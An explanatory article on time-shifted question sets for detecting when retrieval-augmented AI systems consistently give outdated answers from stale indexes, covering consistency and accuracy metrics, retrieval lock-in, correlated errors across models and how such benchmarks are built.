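# Time-shifted question sets: detecting consistent errors from outdated knowledge bases

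## Why steady answers can be wrong answers

A time-shifted question set tests a question-answering system on facts that have changed. For each question, the testers record both the superseded answer, which was correct until some date, and the current answer, which has been correct since. The test matters most for systems that look things up in a stored collection of documents. If nobody updates the collection, such a system can give the same wrong answer every time, and people tend to assume that a steady answer is reliable.

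In an invented example, a basketball player named Jonas Varga moves from Denver to Chicago in July 2026. In October, someone asks an AI agent (a language model that can take steps on its own, such as running a search) "Which team does Jonas Varga play for?" ten times, each in a fresh session. The model's training data stops soon after the move, so it contains years of articles about Varga in Denver and only a handful about him in Chicago.

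With no documents, the agent might answer Denver five times, Chicago twice and Portland (an early club of Varga's) once, and decline to answer twice. With a searchable copy of basketball pages from the spring, it answers Denver ten times out of ten, perhaps with a link to the team's roster. With a copy from September, it answers Chicago nine times and Denver once, on a run where the search turned up an old season preview.

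Anyone who judged these set-ups only by how steady their answers were would pick the spring copy, the only one that never led to the right answer. The ten "Denver" answers are a consistent outdated error, meaning that all or nearly all repeated runs give the superseded answer.

### How an index falls behind its source

A language model on its own gives a closed-book answer, one that comes entirely from its training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a lookup before the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built the system that gave the method its name, and its parts are still recognisable in current ones. They took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut the articles into chunks of 100 words, which gave them 21 million short documents. An encoder turned each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers,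 in such a way that a question and a passage likely to answer it get similar lists. The searchable store of these vectors is the index. When a question x arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the retriever scores each chunk z by how well the two vectors match:

p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

Here d(z) is the chunk's vector and q(x) is the question's vector. The best few chunks (five or ten in training) go to the generator, a language model that produces the answer from the chunks and the question. Many later systems also search by keyword, and most paste all the retrieved chunks into the model's prompt.

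The retrieval score doesn't account for whether a chunk is still true. A page listing Varga as a Denver player matches a question about Varga's team just as well in October as it did in March, even if Varga has changed teams since. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) state in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that retrieval helps only when the evidence is still valid.

Evidence goes out of date in two places. The knowledge base, which is the collection of documents, may lag behind the world, for example because nobody has edited a roster page. The index may lag behind the knowledge base because it is a copy. If a Wikipedia editor corrected an article in January 2019, an index from December 2018 would still return the old sentence.

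Commercial services differ in how they update the copy of the files that they search. According to AWS's *Sync a data source*, customers must run a sync each time they add, change or remove files, and until they do, searches use the earlier version. According to Cloudflare's *Syncing*, the AI Search service syncs every six hours by default, and customers can set the interval anywhere from one hour to a day. Microsoft lets customers refresh an index as often as every five minutes. Gaps of a day or less would hardly matter for most facts. Longer gaps occur when nobody starts a sync or when an expired access token makes indexing fail. Cloudflare also pauses scheduled syncs after an index has gone 31 days without a search. The paused index remains fully searchable, and syncing resumes only some time after searches do, so the first person to search it again may get results from an old copy without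 any sign that it is old.

Users cannot see which of the two lags produced a wrong answer, but testers need to know, so they use a snapshot, which is a copy of the knowledge base or index frozen at a known date.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this as a weighted random choice controlled by a setting called temperature. If the model gives Denver a probability of 0.5 when it reaches the team's name, about half the runs will produce Denver.

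A model often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this happens mostly because the load on the server varies. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The differences inside a model are usually far smaller, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

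Search adds further variation between runs. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, examined a deployed system in which the model decides what to search for, how many searches to run and when to stop, and all of these decisions come from the same random draws. Asked about administrative and usage reporting in a software product, the model ran four searches at once on one occasion, some of them about audit logs, and three narrower ones on another. Different searches return different pages. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) observed that the first search query largely determines the path a run takes. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put each query to Reddit's AI search three times and likewise traced most of the differences between runs to retrieval.

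It helps to write the two sources of variation as one sum. Let D stand for the set of documents that the agent ends up reading. Over many runs, the probability of answer y to question x is

P(y | x) = Σ P(D | x) · P(y | x, D)

with the sum running over all the sets D that the agent might read. The first factor is the variation in searching, the second the variation in reading and writing. An index can steady the answers through either: the searches keep landing on the same pages, or the pages leave the model little room for a different answer.

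Rewording a question can change which documents are retrieved, and the model may respond differently even when the documents stay the same. In an example from *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a bank customer may ask how to close a savings account or what steps to take to shut one down. The paper isolates the model's effect by holding the documents fixed while the wording changes.

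Live web search adds another source of variation, separate from chance inside the model. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) notes that the same query can return different text on different days, because web pages change and the search company may alter its ranking without notice. Ten runs spread over a month are therefore not repeats of the same experiment.

### Consistency and accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow their notion of consistency from aviation and nuclear engineering. A system is consistent if it behaves the same way when run repeatedly under identical conditions. For a question with a short answer, Mehta measures this as the share of runs that give the most common answer. The agreement rate, the probability that two independent runs give the same answer, serves the same purpose. For a question about the present,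 accuracy is the share of runs that give the current answer. For both consistency and accuracy, answers with the same meaning count as one answer, such as "Chicago" and "Varga is with Chicago now."

By these definitions, the agent without documents has a consistency of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.2. With the spring index, its consistency is 1.0 and its accuracy is 0. With the September index, both are 0.9.

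Consistency and accuracy can change independently. A model might name ten different teams in ten runs, all of them wrong. If the spring index then led it to name the same wrong team every time, its consistency would rise from 0.1 to 1.0 while its accuracy stayed at zero. Replacing the spring index with one that yields the correct answer, Chicago, every time would raise accuracy to 1.0 and leave consistency unchanged.

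On a single question, consistency is the share of runs that give the most common answer, and accuracy is the share that give the current answer. Consistency can never be lower than accuracy, because the most common answer appears at least as often as the current one. A system that is always right is therefore always consistent, but people are mistaken when they infer that a consistent system is right, since it may give the same outdated answer on every run.

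It is often reasonable to infer that a consistent answer is correct. A question about Varga's team has many possible wrong answers and only one right one, so if runs err independently, their errors should scatter, and agreement is some evidence of truth. Mehta relies on this in a filter that accepts an answer only when three runs agree. But ten runs that all read the same roster page do not err independently. Mehta calls tasks on which an agent behaves consistently but is still wrong "consistent-wrong". These tasks limit what the filter can achieve, and it would accept the outdated answer from the spring index every time.

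Other researchers have also found consistent but wrong answers in work that doesn't involve outdated documents. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), on medical questions, calls this "reliable incorrectness" and warns that repetition can create a false sense of reliability. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), on legal documents, measures how often a model gives the same label every time and, separately, what fraction of those repeated labels is correct.

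Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 when every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 when half of them succeed. Applied to Varga, it gives 0.36 without documents, 1 with the spring index and 0.64 with the September one. Yet ten runs that each named a different wrong team would also score 1, since the formula only counts successes and failures. That is reasonable for tasks such as booking a flight, where the concern is whether a second attempt would turn out like the first. But it cannot identify a repeated outdated answer, so a test for that has to compare the answers themselves.

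### What a second answer key adds

An ordinary test set has one answer key, written on a particular date. Suppose the key for the Varga question is "Chicago". The agent with the spring index scores zero out of ten. Another agent has an up-to-date index but a poor search function that confuses Varga with a namesake in Toronto, so it answers "Toronto" ten times and also scores zero. Both agents have the same accuracy and are perfectly consistent, so you can't tell from these measures that the first needs a new sync while the second needs better search.

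An outdated answer key is a worse problem. If someone wrote the key in the spring with "Denver" as the answer, the outdated index gets full marks and the up-to-date one gets one out of ten. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) corrects the marking by updating its answers regularly. But marking against only the newest answer still counts "Denver" and "Toronto" as equally wrong, even though "Denver" was once correct.

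With both answers on record, testers can sort every response into one of four groups: the current answer, the superseded answer, some other wrong answer, or an abstention, in which the agent declines to answer or is unsure. Ten responses of Denver and ten of Toronto now fall into different groups. The superseded answer doesn't prove that the index is at fault, because the agent also said Denver five times with no index. Its training data contained the same old fact. To show that the index caused the error, testers have to change the index and see whether the answer changes with it.

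In a short experiment in their 2020 paper, Lewis and colleagues built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between then and December 2018, asked about each post in a fixed form ("Who is the President of Peru?"), and scored the answers from each index against the leaders of both years. If the index determines the answer, the older one should produce the 2016 leaders, which is a much more specific prediction than lower accuracy. They wanted to show that one can update a system that answers from an index without retraining it, so they measured accuracy, not steadiness.

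### The claim in two parts

The claim under test is that a model using an outdated index answers time-shifted questions more consistently, but no more accurately, than the same model answering the same questions without retrieval. In symbols, C(outdated index) > C(no retrieval) and A(outdated index) ≤ A(no retrieval), where C is consistency and A is accuracy, each averaged over the questions.

When a fact hasn't changed, an old page is as good as a new one, and the spring index may well raise accuracy. Overall accuracy on a mix of changed and unchanged facts could therefore rise even if the agent got every changed fact wrong. Time-shifted questions need their own score, with unchanged questions included as controls and scored separately.

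An up-to-date index should steady the answers too, since it also gives the model a definite statement. If the claim is right, the age of the index determines which answer the runs settle on, but nothing in the first part implies that age makes the answers steadier.

Under the second part, accuracy can fall or stay level. It fell in the Varga case, where two runs in ten had answered Chicago but answered Denver with the spring index. Ahmed and colleagues use the term stale-document poisoning for outdated evidence that makes a model wrong on a question it answers correctly without retrieval. This can happen only if the training data contained the current answer and the model can produce it. If the model never gives that answer without retrieval, its accuracy starts at zero, and an outdated index can change only how steady its answers are.

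Either part of this prediction could be false. Answers might be no steadier than before if the agent's searches vary so much that it finds a different old page on each run, or if the pages contradict what the model learned in training and it switches between two teams. Accuracy could rise if an old page contained a hint of a later change, such as a contract that ended in June. A date at the top of the page might also lead the model to abstain. That would leave accuracy unchanged but spare the user a wrong answer, a benefit that would show up only if the scoring counted abstentions separately.

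## Why wrong answers repeat, with and without retrieval

An agent can repeat a wrong answer because it reads the same documents on every run, or because the model would give that answer whatever it read. The sum over document sets in the previous section keeps these causes apart. In words, it is

p(answer | question) = Σ p(answer | question, context) × p(context | question)

A context is the text the model receives along with the question, mainly the documents the search returned. For a closed-book answer, the context is always empty, so all the variation comes from the model.

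Suppose a search of the spring index returns Denver's roster page in 90% of runs and an old forum thread about Varga's years in Portland in the other 10%. The model answers Denver 98% of the time after reading the roster and 60% of the time after reading the thread. Otherwise it answers Portland. The probability of Denver is then 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.942. Two independent runs agree when both answer Denver or both answer Portland, so the agreement rate is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.942² + 0.058², or about 0.89. If someone deletes the thread, every run retrieves the roster page, which raises the probability of Denver to 0.98 and the agreement rate to 0.96. Without documents, the model's ten answers about Varga were five Denver, two Chicago, one Portland and two abstentions, and the same calculation gives 0.34.

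Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, derives a limit on how much the rarer contexts can matter. Let α be the probability of the most common context, c*. Splitting the sum into c* and everything else gives

p(answer | question) = α · p(answer | question, c*) + (1 − α) · r(answer)

where r(answer) is the answer's average probability over all the other contexts. Subtract p(answer | question, c*) from both sides, and the right-hand side becomes (1 − α) × [r(answer) − p(answer | question, c*)]. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the probability of any answer lies within 1 − α of what it would be if c* came back every time. In the example, 1 − α is 0.1 and the actual difference is 0.038. As α approaches 1, repeating the question tests only how the model reads one context.

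A model can give different answers even when the search returns the same page every time. If that page lists Varga's clubs without dates, the model might answer "Denver" on some runs and "Portland" on others. The model can also repeat a wrong answer when the retrieved pages vary. An index frozen before Varga's move has no page that reports it, so ten searches could return ten different pages that all say "Denver". This matters more for an outdated index than for most other retrieval faults, because age affects all the pages on a subject at once.

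Asking the question more times does not correct the error. Mehta points out that the runs in that study were statistically independent, since each was a separate call with a fresh random seed and the documents stayed fixed. But independent runs still come from the same distribution. If the old pages put 98% of the probability on Denver, a hundred runs would give a more precise estimate of that 98% without making Chicago, the correct answer, any more likely.

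### Retrieval-state lock-in

Julka calls this kind of failure retrieval-state lock-in. The search returns the same faulty result on every run, so asking again cannot expose the error. One question was which pharaoh gave his name to the temple in front of the Osireion, a monument at Abydos in Egypt. The right answer is Seti I, but the search kept returning Ramesses II, who has a temple nearby, and the model gave that answer five times out of five.

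Julka ran GPT-4o-mini on six sets of 100 to 250 questions, two medical and four based on Wikipedia, and took five samples per question. Julka tested two methods of searching the same passages. Dense retrieval matches vectors, as in Lewis and colleagues' system. The other method uses a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things with labelled links between them, and falls back on dense retrieval when it finds no good starting point in the graph. Julka calls a wrong answer a silent error if all five samples have the same meaning. Silent errors made up 42% of the 339 errors with the knowledge graph and 59% of the 280 errors with dense retrieval.

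Five identical answers are weak evidence that a model would keep repeating itself. As Julka notes, a model that gives its most common answer 70% of the time will still give it five times in a row about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Julka therefore took twenty samples for each of 100 questions from one of the Wikipedia sets, and 68% of the dense-retrieval errors were still silent. Across question sets, the share of dense-retrieval errors that were silent ranged from 9% on a clinical set, which had only 11 errors, to 84% on a set whose only possible answers are yes, no and maybe. Samples are much more likely to agree when there are three possible answers than when the answer could be any team in a league.

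It is less certain how much of this the search causes. Julka treats the percentages as upper limits on lock-in, because an overconfident model, an ambiguous question or a grading mistake would produce the same pattern. Dense retrieval returned more similar passages each time (an average overlap of 83% to 100%, depending on the question set, against 52% to 99% for the graph), which fits its higher rate of silent errors. The link is weaker across individual questions. Among 74 wrong answers in a separate run, more overlap was associated with less variation, but the correlation was only −0.24, and a smaller set of 22 errors showed the opposite tendency.

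Lock-in can occur with an empty context or with a wrong one. With an empty context, the search finds nothing usable and the model answers from memory. Julka provoked this on the clinical questions by switching off the fallback and several other aids. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 67.0%, and in all 48 silent errors the search had come back empty. In a follow-up on 100 of these questions, Julka made the search pick passages more randomly, which cut the overlap between runs from 67% to 29%. The number of silent errors stayed at 24, which is not very surprising because all 24 came from empty searches.

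In the wrong-context variant, the search returns coherent passages that lead to the wrong answer, as with Ramesses II. This seems to be the usual form in normal operation. With the fallback on, there were 141 silent errors. The logs show the search route for 89 of them, and in all 89 the search had returned something, although that alone doesn't prove that the passages caused the answer. An outdated index would normally produce this variant too, but its pages would be about the right subject and would once have been correct.

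Julka also proposes accepting an answer only if the samples vary less than is typical for that question set, the retrieved passages do not on balance contradict it, and the graph contains a path from the things named in the question to the answer. This rule accepted 86 of 1,117 answers (7.7%), and 91.9% of those were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. Of the 86, 48 came from the clinical set, which Julka had used to tune the graph check, and all 48 were right. On the other sets, 31 of the 38 accepted answers were right (82%). When the same number of answers was picked by agreement alone, 81.4% were right across all the sets, so the two extra checks added about ten percentage points.

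The rule would probably do little against an outdated page. The hardest case in Julka's collection is a question about which country skipped the 1991 Baltic Cup. The right answer is Belarus, but the model answered Estonia every time. The retrieved text supported Estonia, the graph linked Estonia to the cup, and none of the checks gave a warning. A roster page from the spring would support "Denver" just as firmly. Both extra checks compare the answer with stored material, which is wrong in these cases.

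Julka's questions came from standard test sets with one fixed answer each, so they were not time-shifted, and there was no closed-book run for comparison. The results therefore show that steady errors are common with retrieval, but not whether retrieval made the answers steadier or what difference the age of the documents makes.

### Steady errors without documents

The first part of the claim, that an outdated index makes answers steadier, can hold only if closed-book answers vary. The 48 errors after empty searches are a reason to doubt that they do, because the model had no documents and still gave the same wrong answer five times.

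van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, compared answers with and without a document directly. The test used 400 questions from SQuAD, a set in which each question comes with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. GPT-4o-mini answered every question ten times with the paragraph and ten times without it. For 44% of the questions, the model was right every time with the paragraph but gave varying answers without it. For 10%, it was right every time with the paragraph and settled on a single wrong answer without it. Another 13.5% it answered correctly every time either way, and the remaining third fitted none of these patterns. Overall, the paragraph removed about 80% of the spread in the answers.

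This is good evidence that a document makes the answers more consistent, at least when the document is accurate. The 10% is harder to interpret. When the model was asked "What does AFC stand for?" without a paragraph about American football, it kept answering "Asian Football Confederation", which is a valid answer to the question as worded. Van Buuren also compared answers as strings of text, so a change of wording could count as variation, and some of the 44% may be more consistent than they appear.

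Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied closed-book errors that a model repeats when asked the same question again. They took one answer at temperature zero and fifteen more at 0.5, and counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all sixteen meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were self-consistent. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open but suggest misconceptions that are widespread in the training data. An outdated fact that was correct for years might well have the same effect, since the training data would repeat it just as often.

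These errors defeat semantic entropy, a widely used warning sign that measures how far repeated answers spread over different meanings. If n_k of N samples have meaning k, then in its simplest form

H = −Σ (n_k / N) · log(n_k / N)

With natural logarithms, the Varga answers score 1.22 without documents, 0.33 with the September index and 0 with the spring index, although all ten answers from the spring index are wrong.

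Tan and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that vary and 0.46 on self-consistent errors. The low score follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, because a unanimous wrong answer has an entropy of zero, or close to it on a fresh set of samples, and no right answer can have an entropy below zero.

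In more informative tests of other detectors, they trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations. This classifier does not depend on agreement between samples. It scored 0.92 on errors that vary and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. Adding the activations of a second model that had read the same answer raised the score on self-consistent errors to 0.87. So a different model can supply some of the missing signal, at least on questions where the two models' errors differ.

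Reasoning makes errors repeat more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can either write out its reasoning before it answers or answer directly. That makes it possible to compare a model with itself. Althoubi took eight samples per problem and calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

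C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and n_a is the number of these that give answer a. Varga's closed-book run has six wrong answers, five Denver and one Portland, so C is (5 × 4) / (6 × 5), or 0.67.

Switching reasoning on raised C in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five test sets). For the smaller model, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on graduate-level science questions. Part of the increase could have been a selection effect, since a reasoning model gets fewer problems wrong and those are likely to be unusual. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One comparison had too few such problems left, but C was still higher with reasoning on in the other nine.

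Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. But none of the problems depended on a changed fact, and reasoning cannot recover a transfer that is missing from the training data. Testers using time-shifted questions should still keep the reasoning setting the same with and without the index, or they may credit the index with steadiness that came from the reasoning.

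All this limits the effect an outdated index can have. If a model gives the superseded answer from memory on every run, its consistency starts at 1 and cannot rise. Suppose this happens on 40 of 100 questions and the other 60 have an average consistency of 0.5. The closed-book average is then 0.7, and an index that made every answer unanimous would raise it by only 0.3. Testers can measure this baseline only by running the model as many times without documents as with them.

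### Consistency and correctness in agents

Agents that search in several steps can repeat the same sequence of actions from run to run, as well as the same answer. Mehta had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, with the agent searching ten paragraphs that always included the ones it needed. The models were generally more accurate on questions where they were consistent, which Mehta defines as taking at most two different sequences of actions in the ten runs. They were right 82% to 87% of the time on those questions, compared with 41% to 65% on questions where they took four or more different sequences.

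On 36 of the questions, the four models together averaged less than 40% correct. Under a lenient score based on shared words, all four did better on these hard questions where they were consistent than where they were not, by 9 to 16 percentage points. There were 61 cases of a model being consistent on one of these questions, and Mehta's automatic marking scored 52 of them as wrong. That figure exaggerates the problem for two reasons. The models mostly got these questions wrong, so most of their answers would be wrong whether consistent or not. The marking also compared text strings, and about 30% of the 52 were correct answers in another form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", which leaves roughly 36 real errors.

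Consistent errors still make up a large share of a good model's mistakes. Mehta found that 61% of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four models, came on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. A majority vote over three runs improved accuracy by two points at most, because an early wrong step tends to commit the agent to a wrong answer, which the vote then selects.

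Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar pattern in an even larger study of models without search, which used 265,000 samples, with 50 per question. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong in 48% of the cases where its samples agreed more than 80% of the time. Part of this agreement came from a bias toward certain positions in the list of multiple-choice options. A question like "Which team does Jonas Varga play for?" has no such list.

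### When several models share an error

If one model's agreement with itself proves little, agreement between different models might seem a better guide to an error's source. Suppose three models from different companies all read the spring index and answer Denver. The companies trained them separately, so the index is the obvious thing they share.

The strength of this argument depends on how the models would have answered without the index. Suppose the old pages lead each model to answer Denver 98% of the time, so that all three do so in 94% of trials. If each model would answer Denver from memory only 30% of the time, independently of the others, all three would do so in less than 3% of trials. The shared answer is then about 35 times as likely with the index as without it, which is strong evidence that it came from the index. If each would answer Denver from memory 90% of the time, all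 three would do so in 73% of trials. The ratio drops to 1.3, and the shared answer is very weak evidence.

Time-shifted questions tend towards the weak end of this range. The outdated answer was correct for a long time, and the web pages that all three companies used to train their models repeated it. For this kind of question, it may be normal for every model to have learned the same old fact, which had looked like a rare exception to the argument.

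Tan and colleagues provide the best support for the argument. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This suggests that self-consistent errors are mostly specific to one model. But Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large and probably got many of those questions right, which lowers the overlap. The questions also had answers that don't change over time. Where a fact has changed, both models would have learned the same wrong answer from pages that were once correct, so one would expect much more overlap.

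Other work finds more shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. This agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between accurate models, so the errors of the best models from three companies are not independent. Ding also found that models from different companies share confident errors more often than chance would predict.

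What counts as chance is open to dispute. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the conclusion can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. Some questions have one tempting wrong answer, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculates, for each question, how often the other models' wrong answers coincide. On the question about Varga's team, the tempting wrong answer is Denver, so the right baseline is how often the models say Denver from memory. That is far higher than the chance that two randomly chosen team names match.

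The answer key can also be at fault, so it is worth checking first when every model makes the same apparent mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at more than 12,000 multiple-choice problems and 37 models. On seven problems, at least 36 models chose the same option that was marked wrong, and in six of those the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. The same could happen in a time-shifted set if someone dated a player's transfer to the day it was announced, but the player joined the new team a month later.

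Models that share an index usually share a search function too. That function might keep returning the old roster page even though the index also contains the new one, and all three models would then answer Denver.

Testers can separate most of these explanations with two comparisons. First, they can run each model with and without documents. If the answers vary without documents but converge on Denver once the models have the index, the error comes from what they retrieved. Second, they can replace the old copy with a current one without changing the models or the search function. If all three models then answer Chicago, the age of the copy caused the error.

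When the models already answer Denver from memory on every run, replacing the old copy may still change their answer to Chicago, but the old copy did not cause the error or make their answers more consistent. It only left the error uncorrected. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing dates so that even a fact's superseded answer is newer than the models' training data.

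## Building questions whose answers are known to have changed

Testers can use a time-shifted question only if they know the current answer, the old answer and the date the answer changed. Few published test sets provide all three. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares eight sets of questions about changing facts, and only two, including its own, record the old answers. Testers therefore have to build their own questions or recover the old answers from sets made for other purposes.

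### Changed facts and new facts

A fact can be too recent for a model or an index to contain without having replaced an older fact. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) turns updates to Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, into questions for search agents. One example is which country will host ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The answer, Brazil, replaced no earlier answer because the organisers had not chosen a location before. An agent with an older index can abstain or guess, but it has no outdated answer to give.

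Let a(t) be the correct answer to a question at time t, and let T₀ be a date earlier than T₁. The question is time-shifted if a(T₀) and a(T₁) both exist and differ, and unchanged if they both exist and are the same. It concerns a new fact if only a(T₁) exists.

A question's wording can determine whether its answer has changed or is new. "Which team does Jonas Varga play for?" had one answer in the spring and has another in October. "Which team did Jonas Varga join in July 2026?" is about the same transfer but had no answer in the spring. Only the first question can show that an agent is repeating old information.

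### Questions written by hand

The two best-known hand-written sets date from 2022 and 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Vu and colleagues built FreshQA by asking fellow researchers and paid freelancers to write questions whose answers might change. It began with 600 questions, split equally among four classes: never-changing, slow-changing, fast-changing and false-premise. One never-changing question is which breed of dog Elizabeth II was famous for keeping. The answer to a slow-changing question, such as how many vehicle models Tesla offers, typically lasts several years, and the answer to a fast-changing one, such as what Brad Pitt's latest film is, lasts a year or less. One false-premise question is about the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he did not play.

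The writers also recorded the year each answer last changed and a web page that supports it. Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, and set a date for each remaining question's next review. A review can move a question to another class. For example, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023 but would become fast-changing if he married again.

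Each version of FreshQA contains only the answers that are correct on its date, but the old versions stay online, so testers can recover superseded answers by comparing two versions. A copy of the project's page at ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists 54 versions from February 2024 to May 2025, most a week or two apart. It is unclear whether the updates continued after that.

Newer models can answer many FreshQA questions without searching. In 2023, GPT-4 never scored above 15% on questions about fast-changing or recent facts. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) ran newer models on FreshQA without internet access, and GPT-5.2 answered 47% of the fast-changing questions correctly. They conclude that FreshQA is a poor test of search, since a correct answer doesn't show that the search worked. FreshQA can still supply time-shifted questions if testers also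 collect closed-book answers to each one.

For *RealTime QA*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) collected about 30 multiple-choice questions a week from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. In the year to June 2023 they put 1,470 of these questions to several systems, including GPT-3, a model from 2020. Without answer options, GPT-3 gave the expected answer 34.6% of the time with current news articles, 15.3% with no documents and slightly less, 13.3%, with passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. But most of the questions were about new events, so these results are weak evidence about superseded answers.

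Kasai and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 tended to return outdated answers when the retrieved articles did not contain enough information. Their answer key did not include outdated answers, so the scores do not show how often this happened. About a tenth of the questions needed no recent information. For instance, one question from the week Microsoft retired Internet Explorer was about the year the browser debuted.

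RealTime QA may no longer be active. Its project page still describes the quiz as weekly but does not date the latest round. Stanford AIMS's catalogue entry, *RealTime QA*, marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that the best models all score too high to be distinguished.

### Comparing two copies of Wikipedia

Ouyang and colleagues automated the search for changed facts using monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. They compared consecutive versions of each article with a diff algorithm, which programmers use to find differences between two versions of a file, and picked out the sentences that differed. This gave 3.7 million pairs of old and new sentences.

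Most edits do not change a fact, and simple rules removed three quarters of the pairs. In some of the removed pairs, an editor had only replaced a pronoun with a name, corrected a spelling or written "United States" for "USA". The rules also dropped pairs in which the editor had only added or only deleted text. This last rule removes many new facts, because added text has no old value to compare with. It also makes the pipeline miss a transfer if an editor reports it in a new sentence and leaves the old ones unchanged.

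The team ran the remaining 943,000 pairs through a small language model they had trained to recognise factual changes. Three annotators had labelled about 2,000 pairs for this purpose. The model receives each pair as one marked-up sentence, with deletions struck through and additions underlined. It classified 96.8% of the test pairs correctly. About a fifth of the test pairs were real changes, so a filter that rejected everything would have scored 79%. Counting every edited sentence as a change, as an earlier method did, scored 21%.

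The filter passed 134,000 pairs to a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote a question for each pair that the two sentences answer differently. A language model then rejected questions whose two answers meant the same thing, that were unclear on their own, or that mentioned a date or an update. After three failed attempts at a question, the pipeline discarded the pair. This produced 96,124 questions, each with a current answer, at least one outdated answer and the sentences that support them. When people checked 500 questions, at least 98.4% passed on every criterion.

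These checks compare the answers only with the two sentences, so if an editor corrects a wrong birthplace, the resulting question could have an "outdated" answer that was never true. The edit date is also only a rough guide to when the fact changed, since an editor may update an article months after the event. Testers who use questions from this set should look up when each fact changed. They should also check for repeated changes, because more than 4,000 of the questions have two or more outdated answers after only five months.

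### Database records with dates

Wikidata stores many facts with the dates they began and ended, so testers do not have to infer those dates from edits. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, used these records to build the TempLAMA question set. They took facts that began or ended after 2010 and chose nine relations whose answers often change, such as playing for a team. They wrote a fill-in-the-blank sentence for each relation, filled in the 1,000 most frequent subjects and made a separate query for every year, 50,310 in all. For "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", the answer is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. A tester can find an outdated answer by looking up an earlier year.

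TempLAMA divides time too coarsely, into whole years. If two answers were correct in the same year, Dhingra and colleagues accept both. Under this rule, both Denver and Chicago would be correct for Varga in 2026, and testers could not tell an outdated answer from a current one. They need to know the day, or at least the month, of the change.

*PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) contains 6,172 questions about the present, such as "Which team does Cristiano Ronaldo play for currently?" Each question comes with a stored database query that fetches the answer, so anyone can update the answer key by running the queries again. Meem and colleagues published answers for December 2021 and December 2023. A question whose answer changed between those dates is a time-shifted question, and one whose answer stayed the same is a candidate for a control.

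Questions whose answers have changed need to be scored separately from those whose answers have not. Given documents that Meem and colleagues retrieved in January 2024, GPT-3.5 scored 15.5% on the simpler questions against the 2023 answers and 14.8% against the 2021 answers. They explain that some answers had not changed. A total score over all the questions therefore barely distinguishes a current answer from one that is two years old.

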